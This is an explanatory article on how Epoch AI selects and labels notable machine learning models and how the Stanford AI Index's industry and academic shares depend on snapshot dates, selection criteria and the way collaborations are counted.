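# Industry and academic shares of notable machine learning models

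## How models are selected as notable and assigned to a sector

Companies released 32 notable machine learning models in 2022 and universities released three, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. Epoch AI, a research group that studies and forecasts AI development, keeps a database of machine learning models going back to the 1950s, and its staff mark some of the entries as notable. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes a snapshot of the database on a particular day and charts the notable models by year and by sector, meaning the type of organisation credited with each model. The AI Index team does not pick the models, so both counts depend on Epoch AI's rules.

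A model in this sense is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. During training, a computer adjusts the program's parameters, which are numerical values and often run to billions, until the program does its task well. This takes a great deal of arithmetic, and researchers measure the amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations. Epoch AI works it out in two ways for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023:

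- From the hardware: 1,720,320 chip-hours, times 3,600 seconds, times a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, times the 40% of peak that the chips are assumed to reach. The result is about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.
- From the model: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The estimates differ by about 9%, which is close for this kind of work. FLOP measures an amount of computation, not a speed. In its 2023 edition, Stanford HAI described FLOP as a measure of a device's performance, but that describes FLOP per second.

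Epoch AI's database began with 123 "milestone" systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* to trace the growth of training compute since 1952. They were not trying to compare companies with universities, and they warned that the dataset was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes. By late November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, of which 1,128, or 30%, met at least one notability criterion. The AI Index's sector counts exclude the other 70%. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), its researchers came across many of these excluded models while studying other topics, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology.

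Staff also keep adding models from past years, so the counts depend on when the data were copied. The first version of the AI Index team's latest chapter on the subject, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), used a snapshot from 12 February 2026 and listed 87 industry models for 2025. The revised edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), used one from 22 April and listed 93. In both versions, the team cautions that the data are manually curated and are not a census of AI models.

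### The tests and the criteria

Epoch AI's documentation lists three requirements for a model to enter its database. There must be reliable evidence that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. It must have a learning component, which rules out programs that only follow hand-written rules. It must also have been trained. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, because other sources confirm that it existed, even though it has no paper of its own. Epoch AI accepts that *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* was historically significant, but excludes it because the work is purely theoretical and involved no trained model.

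Once a model is in, Epoch AI marks it as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, meaning that it was the best existing model for some task at the time;
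- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the above, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

The cost threshold stays at $1 million until a model costs more than $100 million to train, after which it is 1% of the highest training cost to date. A $500 million model would raise it to $5 million. Training cost includes hardware and energy but not salaries. Llama 2-70B narrowly meets the $1 million threshold, at $1,102,561 in Epoch AI's records. Only 225 entries, 6% of the database, have a cost figure, so outside users cannot check this criterion directly for most models.

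State-of-the-art performance takes more judgement to assess. Epoch AI's staff want good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at "a task of genuine interest". By default, the evidence is a result on a recognised benchmark, a standard test on which research groups compare their models. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has any one of 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. A specialised test with one good conference paper behind it would pass, so this criterion is the most realistic way onto the list for a laboratory with little money and no mass-market product. Staff can also accept other evidence, such as a high-quality study of user preferences. They accepted GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, because its developers had compared it with rival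 models on a weather database, although that database is not a standalone benchmark.

Epoch AI gives examples of how it applies the notability criteria. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, a paper on a system that learned to play video games, meets two of the criteria because it has more than 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art in autonomous gameplay. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* does not qualify because it has too few citations, its models used little compute, and it studied how performance changes with scale rather than attempting record results. Epoch AI's list consists mostly of models that were achievements in themselves or that large numbers of people used, so exclusion is not a judgement on the quality of the research.

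The last two criteria are looser. Historical significance covers models that were outperformed by other techniques when they appeared but influenced later work, such as many early neural networks. The evidence can be citations in later notable models or discussion in textbooks. Staff discretion covers cases such as a model that offers the best performance for its price on an important task but not the best performance overall. Epoch AI lists five possible values for the database's notability criteria field, and none of them is staff discretion, so someone who downloads the data has no obvious way to count the models included on that basis.

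Developers often release a model in several sizes, or several checkpoints from a single training run. Epoch AI prefers to enter the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right, so a company that releases five sizes of one model usually adds one to the count.

### How the definition has changed

The 2022 figure is based on different rules. Sevilla and colleagues mainly chose papers that had a learning component, reported experimental results, advanced the state of the art, and met at least one notability criterion, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable setting. They found these criteria hard to assess for work from 2020 onward, so for that period they made what they called "a subjective selection".

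Later that year Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, described a looser rule for a dataset of 238 models. The earlier rule had generally required an advance on the state of the art. The new rule required only one of four conditions: more than 1,000 citations, widely accepted historical importance, an advance on a relevant benchmark or task, or deployment in an important context such as a widely used search engine. They left out a 52-billion-parameter language model from Anthropic, despite its size and well-known developer, because it met none of these conditions.

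The rules were much the same in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited on 26 February 2024, still sets the citation threshold at 1,000, gives no number for "significant use", and has no cost criterion. According to the guide, staff reviewed the notability field in October 2023 for systems they had failed to mark. The set of notable models for a past year can therefore change even when the criteria stay the same.

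Epoch AI added the cost criterion between late February and October 2024. A copy of its *Large-Scale AI Models* from October 2024 already lists high training costs among the reasons for including a model. The criterion can only add expensive models to the list, and companies train most of those.

The rise in the citation threshold is harder to date. It was 5,000 in Epoch AI's documentation by June 2026, but still 1,000 in a mid-2026 copy of its main data page. That page is also inconsistent about cost, since one passage defines a notable model by four criteria that do not include cost, and another adds a development cost of over $1 million. The changelog has entries for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none mentions citations. The new figure replaced the old one in the documentation at some point between February 2024 and June 2026. It is also unclear whether Epoch AI removed the notable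 label from older models that had between 1,000 and 5,000 citations and met no other criterion.

A writer who gives the criterion as "over 1,000 citations" may be quoting Epoch AI correctly but describing a rule that has since been replaced. The AI Index offers little clarification. Its 2026 edition, from Stanford HAI, gives state-of-the-art advances, historical significance and high citation rates as examples of the criteria, but leaves out cost and number of users, the two most obviously tied to commercial scale.

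### Sector labels

Each entry in the database lists the organisations that created the model and their type. Epoch AI uses "Industry" when the authors work for private companies, "Academia" when they work at universities or other academic institutions, and "Industry - Academia Collaboration" when at least 30% of the authors come from each side. A paper with seven authors from a company and three from a university therefore counts as a collaboration. If the split is eight to two, the university share is below 30% and the model presumably counts as industry, although the definition does not cover that case explicitly. Epoch AI divides collaborations into those leaning towards industry and those leaning towards academia, but the AI Index shows them as one group.

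In the same definition, Epoch AI states that software fills in the type automatically from the organisation field. This is hard to reconcile with the 30% rule, because a list such as "Google, Stanford University" is the same whether half of the authors or one in fifty came from Stanford. The 30% rule was already in Epoch AI's guide of early 2024, without the remark about automatic filling, so the automation may be newer.

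That reading has some support in the processing notes of Our World in Data, a research publication that charts long-run trends and publishes its own version of the sector counts. An earlier version of the notes describes merging ready-made collaboration labels, whatever their leaning, into a single category. The notes to the November 2026 data, in *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, instead describe combining several types of organisation that Epoch AI lists for the same model. If the types now come straight from the list of organisations, a single university on that list might be enough to make a model a collaboration, and the 30% rule would describe an older practice. The evidence is indirect, and the rule is still in Epoch AI's definition.

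The count of academic models leaves out some that universities helped make. In the charts of the revised 2026 edition, Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four notable models for 2025, but the whole academic sector with only two. At least two of Tsinghua's four must therefore have a different label, most likely collaboration. The organisation chart credits a university with any model it helped make, while the sector chart counts a model as academic only if its label is "Academia".

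Some developers are neither companies nor universities. Epoch AI has labels for nonprofits and for research collectives, which are loose groups of researchers without a conventional employer. Its published list of values has no label for government, but the data evidently had one, because Our World in Data's earlier notes place it under "Other" with nonprofits and research collectives. The AI Index charted nonprofits and research collectives separately in 2023 but had a single "Other" line by 2026. Its 2026 chart of organisations has a nonprofit category, which includes the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a laboratory in Seattle. The sector chart has no such category, so Ai2's one model for 2025 is probably in "Other", unless it was counted as a collaboration. A government institute's model would also be in "Other", unless Epoch AI classed the institute as academic.

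The "Other" categories in Our World in Data and the AI Index are not comparable, even though both start from the same database. Our World in Data now uses "Other" for any combination of organisation types with fewer than 20 notable models, and puts models with no type listed in a separate group, "Not specified".

### Notable, frontier and large-scale models

Epoch AI defines two further categories that people often confuse with notable models. Both depend on training compute alone.

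| Category | Rule | Entries, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 |
| Frontier | Among the top models by training compute when released | 138 |
| Large-scale | Trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | 521, including possible cases |

The large-scale threshold is fixed, so more models pass it every year as computing gets cheaper. The frontier threshold rises as the largest models grow. Epoch AI sets it inconsistently, at the top ten in the overview of its documentation and the top five in the definition of the field. A model can fall into some of these categories and not others. Llama 2-70B, for example, is notable on four criteria and well above 10^23 FLOP, but its frontier field is blank.

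The AI Index has more than once blurred the distinction between notable and frontier models. The first top takeaway in the 2026 edition is that industry produced "over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025", but the figure in the underlying chapter, 91.2%, is a share of all notable models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put counts of notable models under a heading about industry's dominance of "frontier AI research". Even if every model with a frontier flag were also notable, they would make up only about 12% of the notable list. The industry share of frontier models may well be higher than 91%, given the cost of the largest training runs, but calculating it would require filtering the database by the frontier flag and counting again.

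## Calculating the share from the yearly counts

Every AI Index edition since 2023 plots the sector counts back to the early 2000s, but the charts print exact numbers only for the newest year. Most of the figures people cite are these first counts for each year. The table lists them for four years, using the 2023 and 2024 editions, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the first version of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

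| Model year | Edition | Industry | Academia | Industry-academia collaboration | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 32 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 2 | 89 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 61 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 95 |

"Other" covers two models from research collectives for 2022, two from government for 2023, and one from a collaboration between industry and government for 2024. The 2026 edition does not break down its two "Other" models.

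Stanford HAI also changed its name for the entries, from "significant machine learning systems" in the 2023 edition to "notable" models a year later. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum dropped the qualifier when it reported the 2022 result, referring to 32 machine learning models from industry and three from academia. Readers could easily mistake these for everything the two sectors produced that year, but they are 35 of the 38 systems that Epoch AI had selected.

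According to Stanford HAI, academia led in releasing models until 2014, and industry has led since. The 2023 and 2025 editions of its AI Index contain nearly the same sentence. None of these statements makes clear whether 2014 was academia's last year in the lead or industry's first. The database has only about 30 notable models for that year, so adding or relabelling a few entries could change the date.

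### Four ways to calculate the share

The 2023 counts best show how much the calculated share depends on how collaborations are classified, because 21 of the 89 models were collaborations.

- **Industry share:** industry models divided by all notable models, or 51/89 = 57%.
- **Industry against academia only:** industry models divided by industry plus academic models, or 51/(51 + 15) = 51/66 = 77%.
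- **Collaborations split in half:** industry models plus half the collaborations, divided by all notable models, or (51 + 10.5)/89 = 61.5/89 = 69%.
- **Academic participation share:** academic models plus collaborations, divided by all notable models, or (15 + 21)/89 = 36/89 = 40%.

A writer could therefore put industry's share at 57%, 69% or 77% for the same year without an arithmetic error. The 57% covers models credited to companies alone. The 77% compares those models with the ones credited to universities alone, but it leaves out 23 models, a quarter of the year's total.

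Splitting the collaborations in half assumes that both sides contributed equally, but the data are not precise enough to support that. If Epoch AI applied its 30% rule, the company share of authors in a collaboration could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Industry's overall share is 64% if it is credited with 30% of each collaboration, and 74% if it is credited with 70%.

Companies took part in at least 72 of the 89 models, or 81%, and academic institutions took part in 40%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both include the collaborations.

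Applied to all four first counts, the formulas give these results:

| Model year | Industry share | Industry against academia only | Collaborations split in half | Academic participation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84% | 91% | 86% | 11% |
| 2023 | 57% | 77% | 69% | 40% |
| 2024 | 90% | 100% | 94% | 8% |
| 2025 | 92% | 99% | 94% | 6% |

The number of models with academic participation fell from 36 in the first count for 2023 to 5 in the first count for 2024. Purely academic models account for 15 of the 31 lost, and collaborations with companies for 16. Their shares of all notable models also fell by similar amounts, 17 and 15 percentage points respectively. Explaining why universities stopped producing notable models by themselves would therefore account for only about half of the change. Companies developed all 61 models in the first count for 2024, alone or with partners.

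The ratio of industry to academic models is a poor substitute for any of these shares. For 2025, it was 87 to 1 in the February 2026 snapshot and 93 to 2 in the April one, so one extra academic model nearly halved it. The industry share fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. The ratio is undefined for 2024 because the academic count was zero.

### Why the editions do not form a series

Each row of the first counts comes from a different snapshot, and Epoch AI changed its selection rules along the way, so the counts are not a reliable time series, even though academic participation appears to jump from 11% to 40% and then fall to 8%. The AI Index's charts don't include updated sector numbers for past years, but a different set of its charts gives yearly totals of notable models, sorted by how their developers released them (open for download, available through an API, unreleased and so on). Comparing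 those totals across two editions shows how much the counts for past years have changed.

| Model year | First count | Snapshot of 17 March 2025 | Snapshot of 12 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | 38 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | 95 | – | 95 |

The first column comes from the sector charts and the other two from the release charts. In both editions, Stanford HAI warns that not every model in the database has a release category, so the totals in the release charts may not match figures elsewhere in the chapter. They match the sector totals for the newest year in each edition (61 and 95), but may not match for older years. Some of the changes could reflect new release labels rather than models joining or leaving the notable list.

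Some running totals in the organisation charts fell when a year was added, so the list must also have lost entries, or Epoch AI must have credited some of them differently. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI credited the University of California, Berkeley with 22 notable models for 2014 to 2024. The next year's chart covered 2014 to 2025 and credited Berkeley with 20. The software company Salesforce went from 15 to 12.

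The sources explain the increases better than the decreases. According to Epoch AI, major models should enter the database within two weeks of release, and staff add others periodically during literature reviews. Additions cannot explain why the 2018 count fell by 14 models, more than a quarter of its total, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions no removals.

Revisions have raised the 2022 total from 38 to 91, so at least 53 of the models now listed for that year were missing when the AI Index team counted 32 models from industry and 3 from academia. If the original 38 are all still listed with the same labels, the industry share for 2022 is between 35% (if companies made none of the additions) and 93% (if they made all of them).

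Industry's share for 2022 may have come down since the first count, which put it at 84%. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave the 2023 share as 60% and described the share as having "steadily increased over the past decade". If that is literally true, the 2022 share in the March 2025 snapshot was below 60%. This is weak evidence, because "steadily" may be loose wording, but it suggests that the 2022 share, the most quoted figure in the series, is also one of the least stable.

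The first count for 2022 may have been especially early. The 2023 edition credits its chart to "Epoch, 2022". In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the year in the credit is the year of the snapshot. If the 2023 edition followed the same convention, the AI Index team counted the 2022 models before the year ended.

Later revisions also shrank the reported drop in releases in 2024. In the March 2025 snapshot, the total appeared to fall by 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI suggested possible causes including larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new modelling approaches. It also noted that Epoch AI might overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage. Eleven months later, the counts for the same years were 119 and 98, a fall of 18%, which leaves less than half of the original drop to explain.

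The 2026 edition reports another decline, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but the difference is too small to rely on. The revised edition's 93 industry models and 91.2% share imply a total of 102 for 2025 in the April snapshot, more than the 98 listed for 2024 in the February snapshot. The 2024 total may also have grown in those ten weeks, so it is unclear whether releases fell in 2025.

Combining counts from different editions can produce a false trend, as the figures for China show. The 2025 edition lists 15 notable Chinese models for 2024, and the 2026 edition lists 30 for 2025, which together suggest that China's output doubled. But the 2026 edition compares 2025 with revised figures for 2024, and on that basis Stanford HAI reports that releases declined in all major geographic areas, including China.

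A similar problem affects the 2024 edition's remark that the gap between industry and academia had "slightly narrowed". In the counts first published for 2022 and 2023, industry's lead grew from 29 models to 36. As a share of all models, the lead shrank from 76 percentage points to 40, which is more than a slight narrowing. The remark makes more sense if the team compared 2023 with a revised count for 2022, since each edition recounts earlier years from its own snapshot of the data.

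### Where to find current counts

Our World in Data has the latest sector series, based on data it retrieved from Epoch AI on 26 November 2026. The file behind its chart contains the current counts for 2022 to 2024 and a count for 2026 marked as incomplete. The page also shows a "last updated" date of March 2025, but the retrieval date identifies the snapshot.

Epoch AI offers the underlying data as spreadsheet files, last updated between 16 and 24 November 2026, and recommends the notable subset for analysis. Readers can filter that file by publication year and count the entries under each organisation type.

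Counts from either source may differ from those in the AI Index, even for the same models. In August 2026, Our World in Data still used the older description of the sector field, which does not mention automatic filling. Both snapshots for the 2026 edition were taken before the description changed. Users also have to decide whether to include models with no organisation type in the denominator.

### University work outside the academic count

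The academic count for 2025 leaves out other university work besides Tsinghua's four models. The February 2026 snapshot labels only one model as academic, but its organisation chart gives universities nine credits: four for Tsinghua, three for the University of Illinois, and one each for Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Shenzhen research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

Nine is also a minimum, because the chart must leave some organisations out. Its bars add up to 90 credits, but there are 95 models and each has at least one developer.

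Most of the university work is presumably labelled as collaboration, but perhaps not all. Only six models are labelled as academic or as collaborations, yet Tsinghua and Illinois have seven credits between them. Either they worked on at least one model together, or at least one of their models counts as industry or "other". The 6% academic participation share for 2025 is therefore best treated as a lower limit on university involvement.

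The first count for 2024 contains no academic models, although the organisation chart lists two each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley. Taking the zero as proof that universities contributed nothing that year is a misreading of the label. The participation share of 8% reflects their contribution more accurately.

### How to quote the figure

1. Give the snapshot date along with the model year. If the edition gives no date, name the edition and call the figure a first count.
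2. State the denominator. "Of all notable models" and "of industry and academic models combined" can differ by 20 percentage points.
3. Say what happened to the collaborations: whether the calculation kept them separate, split them, left them out or added them to academia.
4. Keep the word "notable", and give the counts next to the percentage.
5. For a trend, take every year from a single snapshot.

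A sentence about 2025 that meets these conditions could read, "In Epoch AI's data as of 12 February 2026, companies alone accounted for 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 (92%), and five more were collaborations with universities." One about 2022 could read, "In the AI Index's first count for 2022, companies accounted for 32 of 38 significant systems and universities for three, but later snapshots list more than twice as many models for that year."

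## Checking whether selection and delay distort the share

A correctly calculated share can still mislead if Epoch AI finds or recognises company models more readily than university ones. Academic papers may need years to gather citations, some of the criteria favour organisations with money and customers, and the search for new models has gaps. A few companies also release new models every few months. Each of these would tend to raise industry's share, at least for recent years.

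### Late recognition of academic work

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index counted no notable academic models for 2024. In a footnote, Stanford HAI advises caution because the zero means only that Epoch AI had not identified any academic model as notable. It adds that papers introducing important architectures may take years to become prominent. The footnote misprints the year as 2023, when the count was 15.

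A model can take a long time to qualify as notable through citations. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, profiled Epoch AI's public files for a course at the University of Calgary. Among the 1,270 models with a citation figure, the median was 409, less than a tenth of the 5,000 that the citation criterion now requires. A university model that sets no record usually has to wait for citations. Company papers collect them slowly too, but a company's model can qualify at once through its cost or its number of users.

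If academic models were often recognised late, later snapshots would list more of them for past years. The AI Index's organisation charts allow a rough test, because seven universities and seven companies appear in both the March 2025 and February 2026 versions. After subtracting the models from 2025, the universities' combined credits for 2014 to 2024 rose from 140 to 144 (3%), and the companies' from 390 to 397 (2%). This shows no sign of a large backlog at the leading universities. The test is weak, because eleven months is a short time for citations to accumulate and because universities missing from the chart of 2025 models may each have had one model that year. Subtracting those models could turn the universities' combined gain into a small loss.

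The total for 2024 has since grown from 61 models to 98, which puts a firmer limit on the effect of delay. If the original 55 industry models are still on the list, industry's share would be 55/98, or 56%, even if all 37 extra models were academic. Delay could therefore account for much of industry's lead in the first count for 2024, but probably not all of it.

### Criteria that favour money and reach

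Universities rarely spend millions of dollars on one training run or operate a service with a million monthly users. The models that meet the cost and use criteria therefore come mostly from companies, so part of industry's lead results from how "notable" is defined.

The cost threshold is now well above its original $1 million. The most expensive model in the files that Malik profiled cost $387.8 million in 2023 dollars, and 1% of that is about $3.9 million. Epoch AI separately estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, which would put the threshold at $4.9 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and still puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

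It is unclear how Epoch AI applies the higher threshold to older models. Llama 2-70B cost only $1.1 million to train, but its example entry in Epoch AI's *Records* still lists training cost among its notability criteria. Either staff use the threshold that applied when a model came out, or they have not rechecked old entries.

Training compute can be used to set a rough upper limit on how many models qualified through cost alone. At Llama 2-70B's price per operation, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so nearly every model that meets the cost criterion should also exceed the large-scale threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Malik found 157 models in both the notable and the large-scale files, which is 16% of the 981 notable models at the time. But large models are concentrated in recent years. If all 157 dated from 2023 to 2025, they would make up half of the notable models listed for those years,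 so the cost criterion could still have a substantial effect on the latest shares.

Under the rule, anyone's model can qualify through state-of-the-art performance, even on a specialised benchmark. In some fields, however, a record result may require more computing power than a university has.

The cost criterion cannot explain why industry took the lead or the 32-to-3 count, because Epoch AI added it only in 2024. By the AI Index's dating, industry had taken the lead about a decade earlier, and the data for the count had already been collected. A preference for products may still have contributed, because the earlier rules also counted use in a notable setting.

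The cost criterion could also have contributed to the jump in industry's share from 57% in the first count for 2023 to 90% in the first count for 2024, since Epoch AI introduced it between the two snapshots. The recount of 2023 suggests a small effect, since industry's share for that year rose only to 60%. This assumes that staff had applied the criterion to 2023 models by the time of the recount, and that the 60% is not just the old figure rounded up.

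### Gaps in the search for models

According to Epoch AI's documentation page *Inclusion*, staff look for new models in news coverage, releases from key AI laboratories and benchmark results. They also run an automated web search every week. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but others may take months. These methods are more likely to miss a conference paper from a small university group than a product launch by a well-known company. The first count for a year should therefore overstate industry's share, and later snapshots should correct some of the bias.

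The AI Index team copies the data early in the following year, which leaves little time for corrections. A model released in December 2025 had less than eleven weeks to enter the database before the February 2026 snapshot. By the April snapshot, the total for 2025 had grown by seven models, six from industry and one from academia. Like the models already counted, these late additions came mostly from industry, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

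Coverage also varies by field. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, and Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough in these two fields. It expects worse coverage of specialised domains such as audio generation. In Malik's profile, which covers the whole database, 1,415 entries had language as their only domain, against 22 for audio, 16 for materials science and 15 for Earth science. If universities have a larger share of models in these smaller fields than in language, thin coverage leaves out some of their work. Measuring how much would require comparing the database with an outside list, such as the record holders on specialised benchmarks.

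The long-run trend has a different weakness. Epoch AI has only 215 models from before 2010 and took them mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. If those sources favour academic work, the charts exaggerate the decline in the academic share.

### Several models from one company

Epoch AI's preference for one entry per model family limits double counting, but a company that keeps setting records can still gain many entries in a year. In the first version of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models for 2025, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

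An extreme correction would count only one model per company. The 2025 organisation chart lists 15 companies with 80 credits between them, so this would remove at most 65 of the 87 industry models. The remaining 22 would be 73% of a reduced total of 30. The share would be somewhat higher if some of the credits are for collaborations or for models that two companies built together. Counting developers instead of models gives a similar share of 75%, since 15 of the 20 organisations on the chart are companies and four are universities.

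Frequent releases therefore add perhaps 20 percentage points to industry's share for 2025, but companies would have a clear majority without them. Whether this distorts the share depends on the question. Nineteen notable models are relevant when comparing output, but less so when comparing how many organisations can produce one.

### A check on the public file

The public file of notable models allows more direct tests than the charts do. Epoch AI's documentation, the AI Index chapters and Malik's profile contain no recalculation of the sector shares by criterion, so the exact effect of the cost and use criteria remains unknown. A reader with a spreadsheet program can work it out:

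1. **Load the file.** Record the download date and count entries, not lines of text. Malik found 5,538 cells with line breaks inside them in the main file. This probably explains why DataHub, a site that hosts a copy of the data, reports about 7,400 notable models when Malik counted 981.
2. **Calculate the starting share.** Group the models by publication year and organisation type, and merge the different kinds of industry-academia collaboration. Keep models with no organisation type separate.
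3. **Remove models that qualify only by cost or use.** Drop a model if its notability criteria field contains training cost, significant use or both, and nothing else. Llama 2-70B stays, because it is also highly cited and historically significant. Keep models with an empty field, since staff may have added them at their discretion.
4. **Repeat the calculation by domain.** Separate the values first, because one model can have several domains and the file lists the same combination in different orders. In small fields, several years may have to be combined.
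5. **Test for delay.** Look at models from 2021 or earlier, which have had about five years to gather citations, and compare the same years in an older snapshot. Our World in Data has archived a version of its sector series with data from 17 April 2026, which readers can set against the November data.

A fall in industry's share at step 3 would measure how much of that share depends on the cost and use criteria. The fall may overstate the effect if staff did not note every criterion a model met, because step 3 would then remove some models that had also set records.

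A rise in the academic share for the same year from one snapshot to the next would be evidence of delay. Relabelling could also cause such a rise, because the description of the organisation field changed between the two Our World in Data versions. A lower industry share in older years is not enough to show delay, since companies may have produced less of the notable work then.

### Comparison with other measures

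Other lists avoid some of these problems because they do not use Epoch AI's notability criteria. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs, for example, tracks foundation models, which are very large models that many applications can be built on. The AI Index also counts AI publications and identifies each year's 100 most cited.

| Measure | Year | Industry | Academia | Industry-academia collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
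| Notable models, first count | 2023 | 57% | 17% | 24% |
| Foundation models | 2023 | 72.5% | 18.8% | 6.0% |
| AI publications | 2023 | 7.1% | 84.9% | not separate |
| AI publications | 2024 | 11.5% | 68.1% | not separate |
| 100 most-cited publications | 2023 | 7% | 42% | 25% |

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI reports 108 foundation models from industry, 28 from academia, nine from collaborations between them and four from government. Without the collaborations and government models, industry has 79% of the foundation models and 77% of the notable ones. These similar shares make it less likely that Epoch AI's criteria created industry's lead, but the support is only partial because a list of very large models also favours developers with large budgets.

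By contrast, academia accounts for most publications, although the apparent drop in its share from 84.9% to 68.1% is probably not a real one-year change. Academia's share for 2013 was 85.9% in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition's chart, which also starts in 2013, has a scale that stops at 70%, so the team seems to have revised the whole series. Missing data may partly explain this. The share of publications with no known country rose from 21% to 39% between the two editions, which Stanford HAI attributes to likely changes in metadata coverage, and the sector shares exclude publications with unknown affiliations.

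The 2026 edition counts six industry publications among the most-cited of 2024 and reports that academia again had the most. It gives no usable number for academia because the chart labelled as a sector breakdown repeats the country chart, so the 46 and 41 shown there are the counts for the United States and China.

Academia can lead in publications while industry leads in notable models because the two measures count different things. The AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, against 89 notable models in its first count for that year. Important publications include surveys, theoretical analyses and new datasets that don't introduce a trained model, and companies can release notable models without publishing a paper. According to Stanford HAI, many industrial labs now publish less often or disclose less about their work. Industry accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited publications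 for 2022 but only 7 for 2023, so companies can become less visible in the research literature while their models continue to dominate Epoch AI's list.

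## Testing whether the compute gap explains the shift

The usual explanation for industry's lead is that leading models now need more computing power, data and money than universities have. Computing power is the easiest to test, because researchers can estimate it for individual models and machines. If the compute gap is the main cause, the academic share should have fallen fastest among the models that took the most compute to train, and universities' share of the hardware should be shrinking. The list of notable models is not enough to test this, partly because a model can qualify for it by being expensive to train.

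### The academic share of the largest models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 notable models and identified the top quarter by training compute relative to other models from the same period. Academic laboratories' share of this group fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated the group since 2017 and produced about 81% of it in 2022. The study excluded models that were notable only for wide use or deployment, so that criterion can't explain the result.

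The decline fits the compute explanation but does not confirm it. For the explanation to hold, the academic share must also have fallen more slowly among models trained with less compute. Besiroglu and colleagues show the trend over time only for the top quarter of models by compute. They also plot each sector's share at different levels of compute, but they pool all the years, and older models tend to be both smaller and more likely to come from academia. The AI Index's first counts gave academia 8% of all notable models for 2022 and 17% for 2023, not far from its 10% of the top quarter. Academia may therefore have lost much of its share among models trained with less compute too, although the selection rules and periods differ too much for a firm comparison.

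The other main historical study is Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's 2023 article in *Science*. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites its best-known result, that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues calculated the share among each year's ten largest models and smoothed it over three years. They measured size by the number of parameters, as a proxy for compute, since larger models generally take more computation to train. The proxy is loose because training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes ten times the compute.

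Both studies used Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They do show that academia had almost disappeared from the largest models by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues credit 16 to industry alone and one to academia alone.

### Who owns the hardware

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that came into operation between 2019 and early 2025. Companies owned less than 40% of their combined performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of public owners fell from about 60% to about 15%. Public owners include both governments and universities, so universities own less than 15%, but the study gives no separate figure for them. The dataset contains only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity,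 and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true company share is probably higher.

The performance gap between the largest company and public machines has also widened. Performance rose 2.7-fold a year for leading company systems and 1.9-fold for leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years.

This supports the second prediction, but the timing does not fit well. According to the AI Index, companies took the lead in notable models around 2014, and by 2017 they dominated the most compute-intensive ones. Yet public owners still had most of the recorded capacity in 2019, and US government machines such as Summit and Frontier were at the top of the dataset as late as 2023. Missing data may explain part of the discrepancy, since Google says little about the machines it builds for its own use. Ownership is also a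 poor guide to what academics could use, because public supercomputers served many branches of science and a university group could not normally take one over for months to train a single model.

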